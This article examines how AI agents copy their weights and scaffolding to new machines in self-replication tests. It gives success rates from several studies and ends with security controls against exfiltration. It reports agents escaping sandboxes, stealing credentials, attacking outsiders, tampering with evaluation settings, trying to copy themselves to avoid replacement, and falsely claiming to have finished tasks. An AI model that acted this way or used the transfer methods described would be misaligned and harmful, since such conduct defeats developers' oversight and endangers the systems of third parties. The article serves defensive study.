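# Moving model weights and agent scaffolding to another machine: the transfer step in AI self-replication and the controls that block it

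## What an AI agent must move to copy itself

In AI self-replication, an AI agent sets up a working copy of itself on another computer. The agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, joined to software that lets it run programs, handle files and use the internet. Researchers began testing for this ability in 2023, and by 2026 some agents could carry out the whole process against easy targets in a laboratory. Much of the concern is about what happens after an agent succeeds. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) points out that defenders can't contain a spreading agent at a single point and have to disable every copy.

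A copy can run only if the new machine has both the model's weights and the scaffolding that makes the model an agent. The two differ in size by a factor of millions and are often stored on different computers. Sometimes the agent has to move only one of them.

### Weights, scaffolding and inference

Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and they determine how it turns input text into output text. The developer stores them as files, and anyone with those files and suitable hardware can run the model. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. For large models, it takes servers with GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation. Inference software is mostly public and generic, so a new machine can download it.

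A model on its own only produces text. Scaffolding, which some sources call a "harness", is the program, prompts, tools and memory files that let it act. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023) describes how the two work together. The scaffolding program sends the model a prompt with a goal and a list of available actions. The model may write out some reasoning before it writes its next action. The program parses that text and carries out the action, for instance by running code on a virtual machine or handing a subtask to a second agent. It then adds the action and its result to the prompt and repeats the cycle. This growing prompt holds what the agent remembers of its task, while the weights stay the same throughout.

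Either part can also be swapped without changing the other. Kinniment's team built four agents from three models and three scaffolding programs. One version of GPT-4 ran under two of the programs, and one program ran two versions of GPT-4. All four agents' weights were on the provider's servers, not on the machine running the scaffolding, which exchanged text with the model through an API.

This separation limits what an agent can copy. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains that a language model normally cannot read its own weights, and so cannot copy itself the way a program copies a file. An agent with access to a file system could do so if that system holds its weights file. A defender therefore needs to know whether the agent's tools can reach that file. The paper also explores replication without copying, in which a model writes the code and training material for an offspring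 and trains it from scratch. The models in those experiments have between about 10,000 and 1.2 million parameters, and the largest is about 100,000 times smaller than the biggest model that Air and colleagues copied. At that larger scale, copying the file takes far less compute than training a new model.

### Where the transfer step begins and ends

Kinniment and colleagues worked in the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, which later became METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. In early trials the team told a model that it was running on a cloud server, gave it the goal of gaining power and becoming hard to shut down, and asked for plans, including plans for copying itself to new servers. The 2023 paper gave the ability a name, "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. A system has it to the extent that it can, without help:

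- make money;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its own weights and scaffolding on new systems and improve itself;
- notice that a strategy is failing and try another.

To copy itself, an AI agent must move both its model weights and its scaffolding to another machine. "Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks" (2023) tested agents on twelve tasks, several of which were parts of this process, such as setting up an open model on a rented server, writing a language-model agent, or making an agent restart when its machine does. The agents it tested completed only the easiest of the twelve.

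AI companies included autonomous replication in their safety policies and later gave it less weight. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic first made it a threshold for stricter safeguards, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024, and dropped it from the thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release.

*RepliBench*, a set of tests that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in 2025, breaks replication into four capabilities: obtaining the weights, replicating onto new computers, obtaining resources, and persistence, which means keeping access to the new machine and staying out of human control. The institute adapted fault tree analysis, an engineering method that works backwards from a failure to everything that must happen for it to occur. It reasons that a model probably cannot replicate if it cannot do every component task.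 However, a model might pass every test separately and still fail to carry out the steps in sequence. If the institute's reasoning is right, a defender can prevent replication by reliably blocking one necessary stage, though a stage that is necessary for one kind of copy may not be for another.

Air and colleagues, who work at Palisade Research, ran the stages in sequence and recorded eight milestones. The two schemes line up roughly like this:

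| Stage | Capability in the 2025 benchmark | Milestones in the 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining a machine | Obtaining resources | Finds the target, gets login details, logs in, gains full control |
| Getting the weights and scaffolding there (the transfer step) | Obtaining weights; part of replicating onto compute | Finds the model files, copies the weights across |
| Starting the copy | Rest of replicating onto compute | Starts the inference server, gets an answer from the model |
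| Keeping it running | Persistence | None |

The transfer step begins when an agent has somewhere to send its weights and scaffolding and starts looking for those files. It ends when complete copies of both are on the new machine. Installing inference software and getting a first answer from the model belong to the next stage.

Where the transfer step ends affects how to read published success rates. Air and colleagues counted a run as successful when the copied model answered requests. This happens some time after the transfer step ends, so a failed run may still include a complete transfer of the weights. A model that answers requests is also not yet an agent. The team separately assessed the stricter criterion of whether the copy could launch a new agent and carry on. None of the eight milestones separately records the arrival of the scaffolding.

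### How large the load is

The size of a set of weights follows from a short formula:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A parameter is essentially one of the learned numbers. It takes up 2 bytes if the developer stores it at 16-bit precision, 1 byte at 8-bit, and half a byte at 4-bit. Lower precision makes the files smaller but usually makes the model somewhat worse.

A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, has 1 trillion bytes of weights, or 1 terabyte (TB). This size is an assumption, because the developers of the leading closed models do not publish parameter counts, and a real model could be much larger or smaller.

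The second case is a real model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B from the Chinese company Alibaba, the largest that Air and colleagues copied. At 2 bytes each, its 122 billion parameters would take up 244 gigabytes (GB). The team reports about 119 GB, or just under 1 byte per parameter, so the files were evidently in a reduced-precision format. The model also ran on two GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, which could not have held 244 GB. Estimates of transfer size based on the parameter count alone should therefore include lower precisions too. The "A10B" in the name means that the model uses only about 10 billion of its parameters for any one piece of text. This reduces computation but not the size of the transfer, because all 122 billion parameters must be copied.

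The formula doesn't apply to scaffolding, which is ordinary text and code. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that became very popular in early 2026, the files that make one agent different from another, including its instructions and "personality", total about 50 kilobytes (KB). A new machine can download the rest of the program, which is public. An agent that has built up a history and a to-do list may need to move more, perhaps a megabyte. The 119 GB of Qwen weights is more than two million times as large as the 50 KB of files, and the 1 TB model is 20 million times as large.

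Size also limits which machines can run a copy. The receiving machine needs enough disk space for the files and enough GPU memory to run them, and Air and colleagues note that only a small fraction of the servers on the public internet have suitable GPUs. They expect that fraction to grow, and capable models are getting smaller. Qwen3.6-27B, one of the models that replicated in their test, needs a single 80 GB GPU. If the agent doesn't copy its weights, the receiving machine doesn't need a GPU.

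### Who holds the weights

What an agent has to move, and who can stop it, depends mainly on where the weights are initially stored.

**Closed weights in a developer's data centre.** The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through a service. To copy itself in full, an agent built on such a model would have to get into the systems that store the weights and then move roughly a terabyte out of the developer's network. Taking data out of a protected system without permission is called exfiltration, or self-exfiltration when a model takes its own weights. Access controls, encryption, limits on outgoing data and monitoring have the most opportunity to block a copy here, because the developer controls both the storage systems and the network connections out of them.

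Air and colleagues did not test whether Claude and GPT agents could copy their own weights, and could not have done so from outside the companies. The agents had no access to those weights, so the team gave them Qwen's to copy instead. After a successful run by Claude Opus 4.6, the target machine held a working copy of Qwen and no part of Claude's weights. The result shows that Claude can move and start a large model, but it is not evidence that Claude could get its own weights out of Anthropic.

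**Open weights.** Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so there is no secret to protect, and the weights are often already on the machine where the agent is running. In most of the successful Palisade runs, the agent copied the weights directly from the old machine to the new one. In a smaller number, it downloaded them from Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing models, without the researchers suggesting it. In those runs the weights did not leave the original machine, so a control on data leaving that machine could have caught only the small scaffolding files.

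Closed weights can also end up in this group if someone leaks or steals them. Kinniment and colleagues left exfiltration out of their definition of ARA so that it would still be useful after a leak or theft. An agent may then be able to get the files as easily as those of any open model, and the question is what it can do with them.

**API-only replicas.** An agent can also copy only its scaffolding and have the copy call a model that someone else hosts. The copy has the same instructions and memory files as the original and may well use the same model, but the agent does not need to obtain or move any weights, so weight security does not prevent this kind of copying. The copy needs an account with a model provider and usually a way to pay. It depends on the provider at every step, and the provider can refuse to serve it. Stopping such copies therefore falls mostly to the companies that host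 models and rent out servers.

### Leaving a sandbox is not carrying off weights

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four things that news reports in 2026 often conflated when they described AI systems as "escaping" or "going rogue": breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system. Breaking out means leaving the environment that was supposed to confine the agent. Both had happened by October 2026, when Sourbut wrote. He judged that full escape and insider infiltration were still hypothetical, though "perhaps nearby".

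His running example is the attack on Hugging Face earlier that year. Scientific American reported that OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model on a benchmark of hacking skill, and had loosened the usual safeguards to see what the models could do. An agent found an unexpected way out of its sandbox, the test environment that was supposed to be isolated, and reached the internet. It then broke into Hugging Face to look for information about the benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also got out of a sandbox in 2026, after finding and exploiting real vulnerabilities, but Air and colleagues note that this incident involved neither weight transfer nor replication.

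Both cases are easier to understand if we consider the agent's scaffolding and weights separately. A sandbox usually confines the machine where the scaffolding carries out actions, while the weights sit on separate inference servers. An agent that escapes the sandbox can reach more systems, but each new action still starts with a request to the developer's servers, so the developer can stop the agent by refusing those requests. This doesn't help the owner of a system the agent has already broken into, but it does mean the agent cannot yet run without its developer.

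A full escape would remove that dependence. For a closed-weight model, it would require everything a breakout does, plus access to the weights, a way to get them out of the network, and a machine able to run them. Insider infiltration would start with an AI system misusing access that an organisation had given it. If the organisation were an AI developer, the system might already be past some of the barriers between an outside attacker and the weights.

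## How well agents have moved weights in tests

Most published tests treat the transfer step as one stage of a longer task, and only some count it separately. The tests also differ widely in the access the agent starts with. In the easiest, the agent can read its own weights and has permission to use a second machine. Harder tests either put some protection around the weights or make the agent break into the second machine first, but none described here does both.

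### Tests that gave the agent a second machine

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai gave 32 open-weight models the same scaffolding and told each resulting agent to set up a running copy of itself on another machine. Each agent had ten attempts, and 11 of the 32 succeeded at least once. The team excluded closed models such as OpenAI's o1 because a copy of an agent built on one would still depend on the developer's servers.

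The other machine was a container, a sealed-off software environment that behaves much like a separate computer. The agent received credentials for a login service that provided the container. It then had to move its files there, install any missing software, and start both the model and the scaffolding. A run succeeded only if both were running at the end and the copied agent answered a greeting, so every success included a complete transfer of weights and scaffolding. The test was stricter on this point than Palisade's later one, which required only an answer from the copied model.

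The test was easy in other respects. Both containers were on the same physical server, so the files never crossed an outside network, and the agent had permission to read the files and write to the destination. The results are good evidence that an agent can identify the files it consists of and get them running somewhere else, but not that it can get them past people trying to stop it.

The two most successful agents ran on Mistral-Large-2411, which has 123 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-32B, which has about 33 billion. Each succeeded in seven of ten runs. At 2 bytes per parameter, the Qwen weights take up about 66 GB. The Mistral model had to run on the target's single 80 GB GPU, so the agent presumably moved a reduced-precision version, which would be about 62 GB at 4 bits per parameter. The smaller Qwen2.5-14B also succeeded in some runs, but its success rate is listed as 30% in the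 paper's results and 10% in its introduction.

Earlier tests were less demanding. According to Pan and colleagues, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had their agents move and start Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, and METR used an even older one, GPT-J. The companies reported that their agents could complete few of the important replication tasks. Pan's team suspects that weak scaffolding held those agents back, but could not confirm this because the companies had not published enough about their scaffolding. The explanation is plausible, since the team notes that its own successful models rank well below the companies' models on public leaderboards.

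General ability predicted fairly well which agents succeeded. The correlation between success rate and score on LiveBench, a public test of general ability, was 0.69, and no model with an average score below 39 produced a working copy. An ordinary model upgrade is therefore likely to improve an agent's ability to copy itself, even if the developer didn't train that skill.

Pan and colleagues scored each agent by the average number of milestones it passed, so the scores don't show how many failed runs had still moved the weights. They gave models with more than 30 billion parameters two hours and the rest 40 minutes, based mainly on how long the files took to transfer. They compared the limit to the time a human supervisor might take to notice. In a separate experiment, they gave an agent running on Qwen2.5-72B a target with too little free disk space. The agent deleted existing files to make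 room, so a nearly full disk is a poor barrier if the agent controls the machine.

Agents replicated more often in two later reports from Shanghai AI Laboratory, but replication took far less work in those tests. One of them, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), tested each agent on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of servers whose management software starts and stops programs on request. The agent ran an overloaded service and was told to restore it to normal. The instructions did not mention replication. Agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B launched at least one new copy in all ten runs. The Qwen agents launched 66 copies, many more than the task needed, and the agents on each Claude model launched 20.

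These agents never had to find, copy or install a weights file. They asked the cluster for another instance of a program already set up there, and the management software created it. None of the experiment's four milestones records a file transfer. The Claude, GPT and Gemini agents also ran on machines without GPUs and reached their models through the companies' APIs, so their copies were API-only replicas. Claude's 100% replication rate in this test is therefore not evidence about whether it could move its own weights.

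The follow-up report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), used the same cluster but added an automated process that kept shutting down instances of the agent's service. Launching more instances in the same place didn't help for long. To keep the service running, the agent had to create a separate deployment that the process would not shut down. Most agents launched copies, but far fewer found this solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, succeeding in 70% of runs. Qwen2.5-72B launched copies in 80% of runs but never escaped the shutdowns. The models in this experiment were released in 2024 and 2025, though other parts of the report cover newer ones.

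In both experiments, the important control for a defender is the permission to launch programs. An agent with that permission can replicate inside a cluster without carrying out the transfer step itself, so a monitor for unusual file movements may detect only the cluster's normal activity. Instructions were an unreliable substitute for removing the permission. When the Shanghai AI Lab researchers told agents in the first experiment not to use any cluster resources, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped replicating entirely, but Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode off still replicated in 90% of runs.

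### RepliBench and protected weights

RepliBench comes closest to testing the transfer step against security controls. AISI built 86 tasks in 20 families, and in one family the agent has to move a set of weights from a protected system to another server despite security measures of varying strength. AISI gives encrypted weights as an example of these measures, so this is the only test described here in which the agent faced encryption.

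AISI reported in 2025 that models could exfiltrate weights "under simple security setups" but still struggled with more realistic defences. It listed those defences among the few obstacles holding back replication as a whole, along with identity checks and the difficulty of setting up a lasting agent deployment from scratch. This is the most direct evidence from any of these tests that security controls affect the transfer step. However, it comes from models of early 2025, and the published summary gives no results for individual defences, so a defender can't tell from it whether encryption or some other measure stopped the agents.

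The benchmark's headline scores need some care. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when AISI counted only the hardest version of each. The measure is pass@10, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, then:

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)^10

A pass@10 of 50% requires a per-attempt success rate *p* of only about 7%, or one success in 15 attempts. Pass@10 is a sensible measure for an agent that can fail repeatedly without consequences. If the first failed attempt on the weights raises an alarm and someone shuts the agent down, *p* matters much more, and it may be far lower than the published score.

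Other problems could have made the scores too low. AISI found that models sometimes claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, refused after noticing that the environment was simulated, or quietly skipped parts that seemed unethical. Some also stopped early despite instructions to continue. A low score can therefore reflect reluctance as well as inability, and a developer needs to know which it was before using the score to argue that a model cannot exfiltrate weights.

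Scores on the benchmark have risen quickly. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. Those 11 evaluations cover all four of the benchmark's capabilities, so the rise reflects more than the transfer step. Models were strongest at obtaining money and computing power and weakest at replicating onto the new machines and staying there. AISI judged them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete all the steps in sequence without being noticed.

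### The Palisade test

Air and colleagues made the agent break into the target before it could transfer anything. In the main experiments, each run used two containers on a GPU server, linked by an isolated network. One container held the weights and scaffolding, and the other ran a web application with a security flaw that the researchers had planted. The agent had to find and exploit the flaw to take control of the second container, then set up a working model there. The Qwen agents copied the models they were running on, and the Claude and GPT agents copied Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

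The team recorded each milestone, so the transfer can be separated from the steps before and after it. The counts below exclude runs in which the agent refused the task.

| Model | Runs | Found the weights | Obtained the weights | Share of finders that obtained them | Working copy, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 35 | 8 | 23% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 86% | 16% |
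| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 100% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 42 | 20 | 48% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 78 | 22 | 28% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 34 | 29 | 85% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 12 | 9 | 75% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 0 | 0 | n/a | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 7 | 4 | 57% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 27 | 27 | 100% | 33% |

The transfer was the main obstacle for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. It found the weights in nearly all its runs, but in about three quarters of those it failed to get them onto the target. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded at this step in all 35 runs. With so few runs, its true success rate could still be around 90%, but chance can't plausibly explain the improvement from Opus 4's 8 successes in 35. The GPT models improved less smoothly. GPT-5.1 did worse at the transfer than GPT-5, and then GPT-5.4 succeeded 85% of the time.

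The strongest models now mostly fail at the next stage, getting a large model to run on an unfamiliar machine. Opus 4.5 obtained the weights in 32 runs and started an inference server in 26 of them, but got an answer from the copied model in only 6. GPT-5.4 obtained the weights in 29 runs and started a server in only 12, although every server it started worked. Qwen3.6-27B obtained the weights in 27 runs and failed to start a server in 11 of them. Opus 4.6 failed to start a server in just one run, and in another five the server started but the copied model didn't answer.

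The end-to-end rates therefore understate the risk for anyone who has to protect weights. Opus 4.5 succeeded end to end in 16% of its runs, but a complete set of weights reached the other machine in 86%. If those weights had been secret, most of the harm would already have been done, because a person could later start the model that the agent had failed to start. The end-to-end rate is a better measure of the risk that agents will spread without human help.

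The older Qwen model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, often failed at a different step, handing the copying to a second agent. In the Qwen runs, the agent that broke in was supposed to start this second agent so that neither would fill its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained full control of the target in 30 runs but started the second agent in only 15. Once its agents had the weights, they always got the model working. Among the smaller models, results changed a lot from one version to the next. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B never found the weights, while its successor, with the same number of parameters, found them seven times and transferred them four times.

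The Qwen agents can be compared only roughly with the Claude and GPT agents, which did everything in one session with different scaffolding. Qwen3.6-27B also had a much smaller model to copy. A comparison with Pan's test is more informative if it leaves out the break-in, because Pan's best agents had legitimate access from the start. Among runs that had gained full control of the target, Opus 4.6 produced a working copy 83% of the time, Qwen3.6-27B 57% and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B 30%. Pan's best agents managed 70%.

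The figures for obtained weights also include downloads from a public repository. Air and colleagues saw these most often with Opus 4.6, the Claude model with the 100% success rate, so some of its 35 transfers may not have involved moving much data out of the original machine. For someone protecting closed weights, the 100% is best read as the rate at which the agent obtained the files by any available route, since no public repository would hold a copy of a secret model.

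GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and Opus 4.6 in 4 of 40. If refusals count as failures, their end-to-end success rates fall to 15% and 72%. Refusals were inconsistent and depended on how the researchers described the task, so they are not a reliable control on the transfer.

According to Air and colleagues, most failures after the handoff to a second agent happened because the agent ran out of context or the transfer timed out, which they distinguish from a lack of capability. Better scaffolding could probably fix the context problem. The timeouts are more interesting for a defender, because a slower connection should cause more of them. But none of these experiments varied the connection speed, and an agent with more time or a longer timeout could wait for the transfer to finish.

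### Copies that made further copies

The Palisade team also tested whether a machine that an agent had set up could be used to make another copy. After a successful run, they saved the target's state, started a new agent from it and gave that agent a new target. Among the runs with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B that found the weights, 22 of 49 obtained them in the second generation and 16 of 24 in the third. The end-to-end success rate fell from 19% in the first generation to 9% in the second and 6% in the third. The targets had different flaws, so the drop isn't clear evidence that the copies were worse agents.

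In those runs, the researchers' own software started each new agent. In a smaller set of runs, the copying agent had to launch the next one itself. It produced a working copy in 2 of 32 runs with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and 1 of 16 with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. These runs are a better test of whether the scaffolding arrived in usable form, but three successes are too few to estimate the success rate precisely.

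The most realistic transfer took place outside the containers, on four virtual machines the team rented in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The team started Qwen3.6-27B on the first machine with a single set of instructions. At each step the agent broke into the next machine, transferred its weights and scaffolding there, and launched a new agent. The chain reached the fourth machine in 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human involvement.

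If the files were stored at 2 bytes per parameter, each copy was about 54 GB, and the three transfers totaled 162 GB. That averages around 17 megabytes per second over the whole run, and the rate during the transfers themselves must have been higher. Long distances and ordinary internet connections did not prevent the transfer of a model this size. But this is one successful chain, with no count of failed attempts, so it is weak evidence of how often such a chain would work.

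### Controls the tests left out

None of these agents took a closed model's weights from its developer. The Claude and GPT agents copied Qwen weights from their own machines, and their instructions stated that the weights were there, so they only had to search one computer to find the files. An agent inside an AI company would first have to reach whatever separate systems store the company's weights, and only some of the RepliBench tasks resemble that problem.

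The table compares the tests on the points that matter most to a defender of weights.

| Test | Weights the agent had to move | Encrypted weights | Egress limit | Transfer measured separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Its own | None described | None described | No |
| Shanghai AI Lab and Liu and colleagues | None | None described | None described | No |
| AISI (RepliBench) | A set supplied for the test | In some tasks | None described | Yes |
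| Air and colleagues | Its own for Qwen agents, Qwen's for the others | None described | None described | Yes |

None of the published descriptions of the four tests mentions an egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave a protected network in a given time, so the results don't show how an agent would cope with one. Palisade's high transfer rates came from tests in which the agent had readable files, an open connection and control of the receiving machine. They don't apply to a network where any of those conditions is missing.

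The Palisade targets were also easier than real ones. They had no web-application firewall, no limit on repeated requests, no intrusion detection and no security software monitoring the machine. Each had a single low-difficulty flaw and stored login details where a successful intruder would find them, which Air and colleagues acknowledge is rare in real applications. The instructions named the target, so the agent didn't have to look for one. The team thinks finding a reachable, vulnerable server with suitable GPUs is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. Most of these simplifications make the break-in easier, but intrusion detection and security software could also interrupt a transfer already under way.

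The tests may also understate what agents can do. Air and colleagues used general-purpose scaffolding, did not train any model for the task, and did not tune their instructions for particular open-weight models. The newest closed models they tested came out in February and March 2026, and developers have released more capable ones since. AISI's published trend stops in the summer of 2025. Given how much the Claude results changed in nine months, a defender shouldn't assume that a current model has the weaknesses of these older ones.

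### Doubts about size and traffic

Several outside experts thought the Palisade results were less alarming than they sounded. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that copying a full language model "is not like copying a small worm across a network". He thought a model as powerful as Claude Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself currently because of the resources it would need. Experts also told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably produce a lot of suspicious traffic.

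Another expert, Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School, described the Palisade agent as "a worm with a planner attached", but agreed with the researchers that the speed of improvement was new. The researchers answered the doubters by arguing that the trend matters more than the present limits. In the paper, Air and colleagues accept that a large closed model would be harder to copy, because it would first have to get its weights out and might need specialised hardware to run. They expect these barriers to weaken as smaller models become more capable.

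The researchers agree that large transfers, unusual GPU use and new inference servers are visible in principle, but give several reasons a defender might still miss them. The agents did not all transfer the files or set up the copies in the same way, so there was no single pattern to look for. Moving large models and starting inference servers is routine in organisations that work with AI. Each replication took only 30 to 60 minutes, while a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant, cited in the paper, found that the typical organisation takes 10 days to detect an intrusion.

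The argument about routine traffic is the strongest of these, because a copy needs a machine with suitable GPUs, and such machines are often in places where people move large models every day. The experts' objection is stronger on an ordinary office network. The Mandiant figure is weaker evidence because it is a median for intrusions in general, many of which involve no large transfer, and it doesn't show how quickly a defender watching for one would react.

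Watkins was talking about the largest closed models, while the agent that crossed three continents was moving Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on a single GPU. His objection could hold for Mythos but not for Qwen3.6-27B. Neither side has measured whether a network monitor would catch the transfer, since the Palisade team did not include one in its test.

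## Limiting who and what can reach the weights

Every agent in the Palisade test started with model files that it could read. A developer of closed models can remove that condition because it decides which people, programs and machines may open its weights. Its controls have to block unauthorized access by outside thieves, its own staff, and the model itself when it works inside the company as an agent.

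### Thieves, staff and agents

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024), explains that thieves would want the weights because they contain the results of everything the developer spent on computation, data and research. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief can run the stolen model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words), without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. By RAND's count, the weights of a leading model had leaked at least once by 2024, and perhaps twice, and nobody can reverse such a leak.

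Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) divides the theft of model weights into stages. A thief who starts without any access compromises an employee's device, a supplier, an office or a cloud service, uses that foothold to gain wider permissions, and then takes the data out. Access controls mainly protect against the second stage. If they work, a thief who has taken over an ordinary employee's laptop still can't open the weight files.

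Employees don't have to break in, and those who work with the weights directly may already have permission to read them. *Security*, a talk by Thiergart (2025) on protecting data centres and weights, gives the example of an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design, even though most of the industry looks to Google as a leader in security.

Like an employee, an AI agent inside the company needs credentials to write code or run experiments. These are the passwords, tokens and keys that prove its identity to other systems. Thiergart argued that developers should treat such models as a new type of insider threat. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for AI developers, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) also count models that try to exfiltrate themselves as insiders. They expect defences against hostile states to address many of the same risks, but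 their first version has no measures specific to misaligned models.

Many of the usual precautions against bad employees don't work on an agent, including the interviews with referees, criminal record checks and restrictions after leaving that the draft standard calls for. Agents can also run in large numbers and share what they find. But a developer can restrict an agent far more tightly than any employee would tolerate, because it controls the scaffolding through which the agent acts and can remove permissions without worrying about morale.

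An AI agent can easily fall outside a security plan. Anthropic calls insiders "basic" if they have no access to systems that process weights, and "sophisticated" if they have such access or can request it for a limited time. Its 2025 controls were meant to stop only basic insiders. Anthropic wrote these definitions with people in mind, but an agent that helps run training or inference could easily have the access of a sophisticated insider.

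### What agents have done with their access

The early evidence came from contrived tests. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, reported that some models tried to copy their own weights to another server after reading that their developer planned to replace them. The researchers had planted the messages, and the "weights" were dummy files. The tests showed that a model could generate a plan to copy itself and carry it out, but not how often one would do so in ordinary work. A year later, AISI reported no spontaneous attempts at replication.

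In July 2026, agents at OpenAI got much further into a developer's real systems during the same hacking evaluations that had led to the attack on Hugging Face earlier that month. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents broke out of their containers on July 19 and gained administrator control of a cluster of research servers. They also read 956 secrets from a cloud service that stores passwords and keys, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. According to another OpenAI account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026), agents also changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code that day.

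OpenAI's report gives no sign that the agents reached any weights. Its fairly detailed list of what they read, created and changed includes no weights files. But OpenAI doesn't state that the weights were out of reach, or say whether any of the 956 secrets would have given access to the place where it kept them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) doesn't settle the matter, because it covers only June 26 to July 13.

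The company's response suggests that it took the risk seriously. By July 23 it had moved the checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) for the model family behind most of the Hugging Face attack into restricted storage, deleted the copies in their original research locations and begun replacing the encryption keys. This means copies of these weights had been in ordinary research storage before the incident.

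On July 19, the agents acted faster than the responders. The monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and the agents read the secrets at 14:43, according to OpenAI's timeline. Responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37. An access control may therefore have to hold for several hours on its own, even after a company has noticed something odd.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a case from later that month in which agents attacked outsiders. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access. None of them tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems.

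In both incidents the agents seem to have been trying to complete their assigned task, and nothing suggests that they were trying to copy themselves. This is only mildly reassuring, because OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up and used more out-of-bounds methods the longer they worked. An agent that collects every credential it finds may end up with one that gives access to the weights, whatever it was looking for.

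### Fewer copies and fewer readers

A developer has to know where all the copies of its weights are before it can protect them. A large model may have many training checkpoints, plus copies for inference, fine-tuning and evaluation. Thiergart said in May 2025 that researchers at some labs still had weights on their own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become rarer. A copy on a laptop is only as secure as the laptop, and a coding agent running there with the user's permissions may be able to read the file.

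RAND recommends keeping all copies on a limited number of monitored systems and reducing the number of people authorized to access the weights. This helps against all three kinds of mover, and the other controls depend on it, since a strict approval process for the main store doesn't protect a forgotten copy elsewhere. Forgotten copies can be hard to find even when a company is looking for them. OpenAI reported that all workloads using the affected model family were shut down by July 23, but it then found another checkpoint from that family still in light use and shut it down on July 29.

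Keeping fewer copies of the weights makes work somewhat less convenient for researchers, who can no longer use a nearby machine and have to run their experiments at the central store, perhaps waiting for time on it. Developers can also consolidate only so far, because a company with customers around the world needs copies in several data centres, some of which belong to other firms. Anthropic requires those firms to have equivalent controls.

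The developer then has to decide who may use the remaining copies, and for what. Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the permissions its work requires. Someone who tests a model's answers, for example, needs to run the model but does not need to read its weights. A thief who takes over the tester's account can then only run the model. The same limit applies to an agent working under that account, because it inherits the tester's permissions.

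Least privilege also covers permissions with no obvious connection to weights. In the Shanghai tests, permission to launch programs was enough for an agent to replicate inside a cluster without reading a weights file. In OpenAI's incident, control of the cluster let agents create new programs with access to the underlying machines. Reviewing only who can open the weights directory would miss both.

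Researchers often can't predict what access they will need, so narrow permissions lead to more requests, more waiting and sometimes a dropped idea. Thiergart warned that the extreme compartmentalization common in US government programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs" to AI companies. A developer can limit the lost productivity by being strict about permission to read weights and more relaxed about access to its research code. That would do less to protect its research secrets, but protecting them is a separate problem from preventing the transfer of weights.

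### Two-party authorization

Some people will still need access to the weights. Two-party authorization prevents any one person or process from approving this access alone. In Anthropic's version, an employee must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get approval from a second party at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

This stops a thief who has taken over one account, and an employee acting alone. It should also stop an agent that has found an engineer's password, because the agent would still need the physical key and someone else's approval. Because each approval has a written reason and an expiry date, the list of legitimate access is short, which makes any other access to the files easier to notice.

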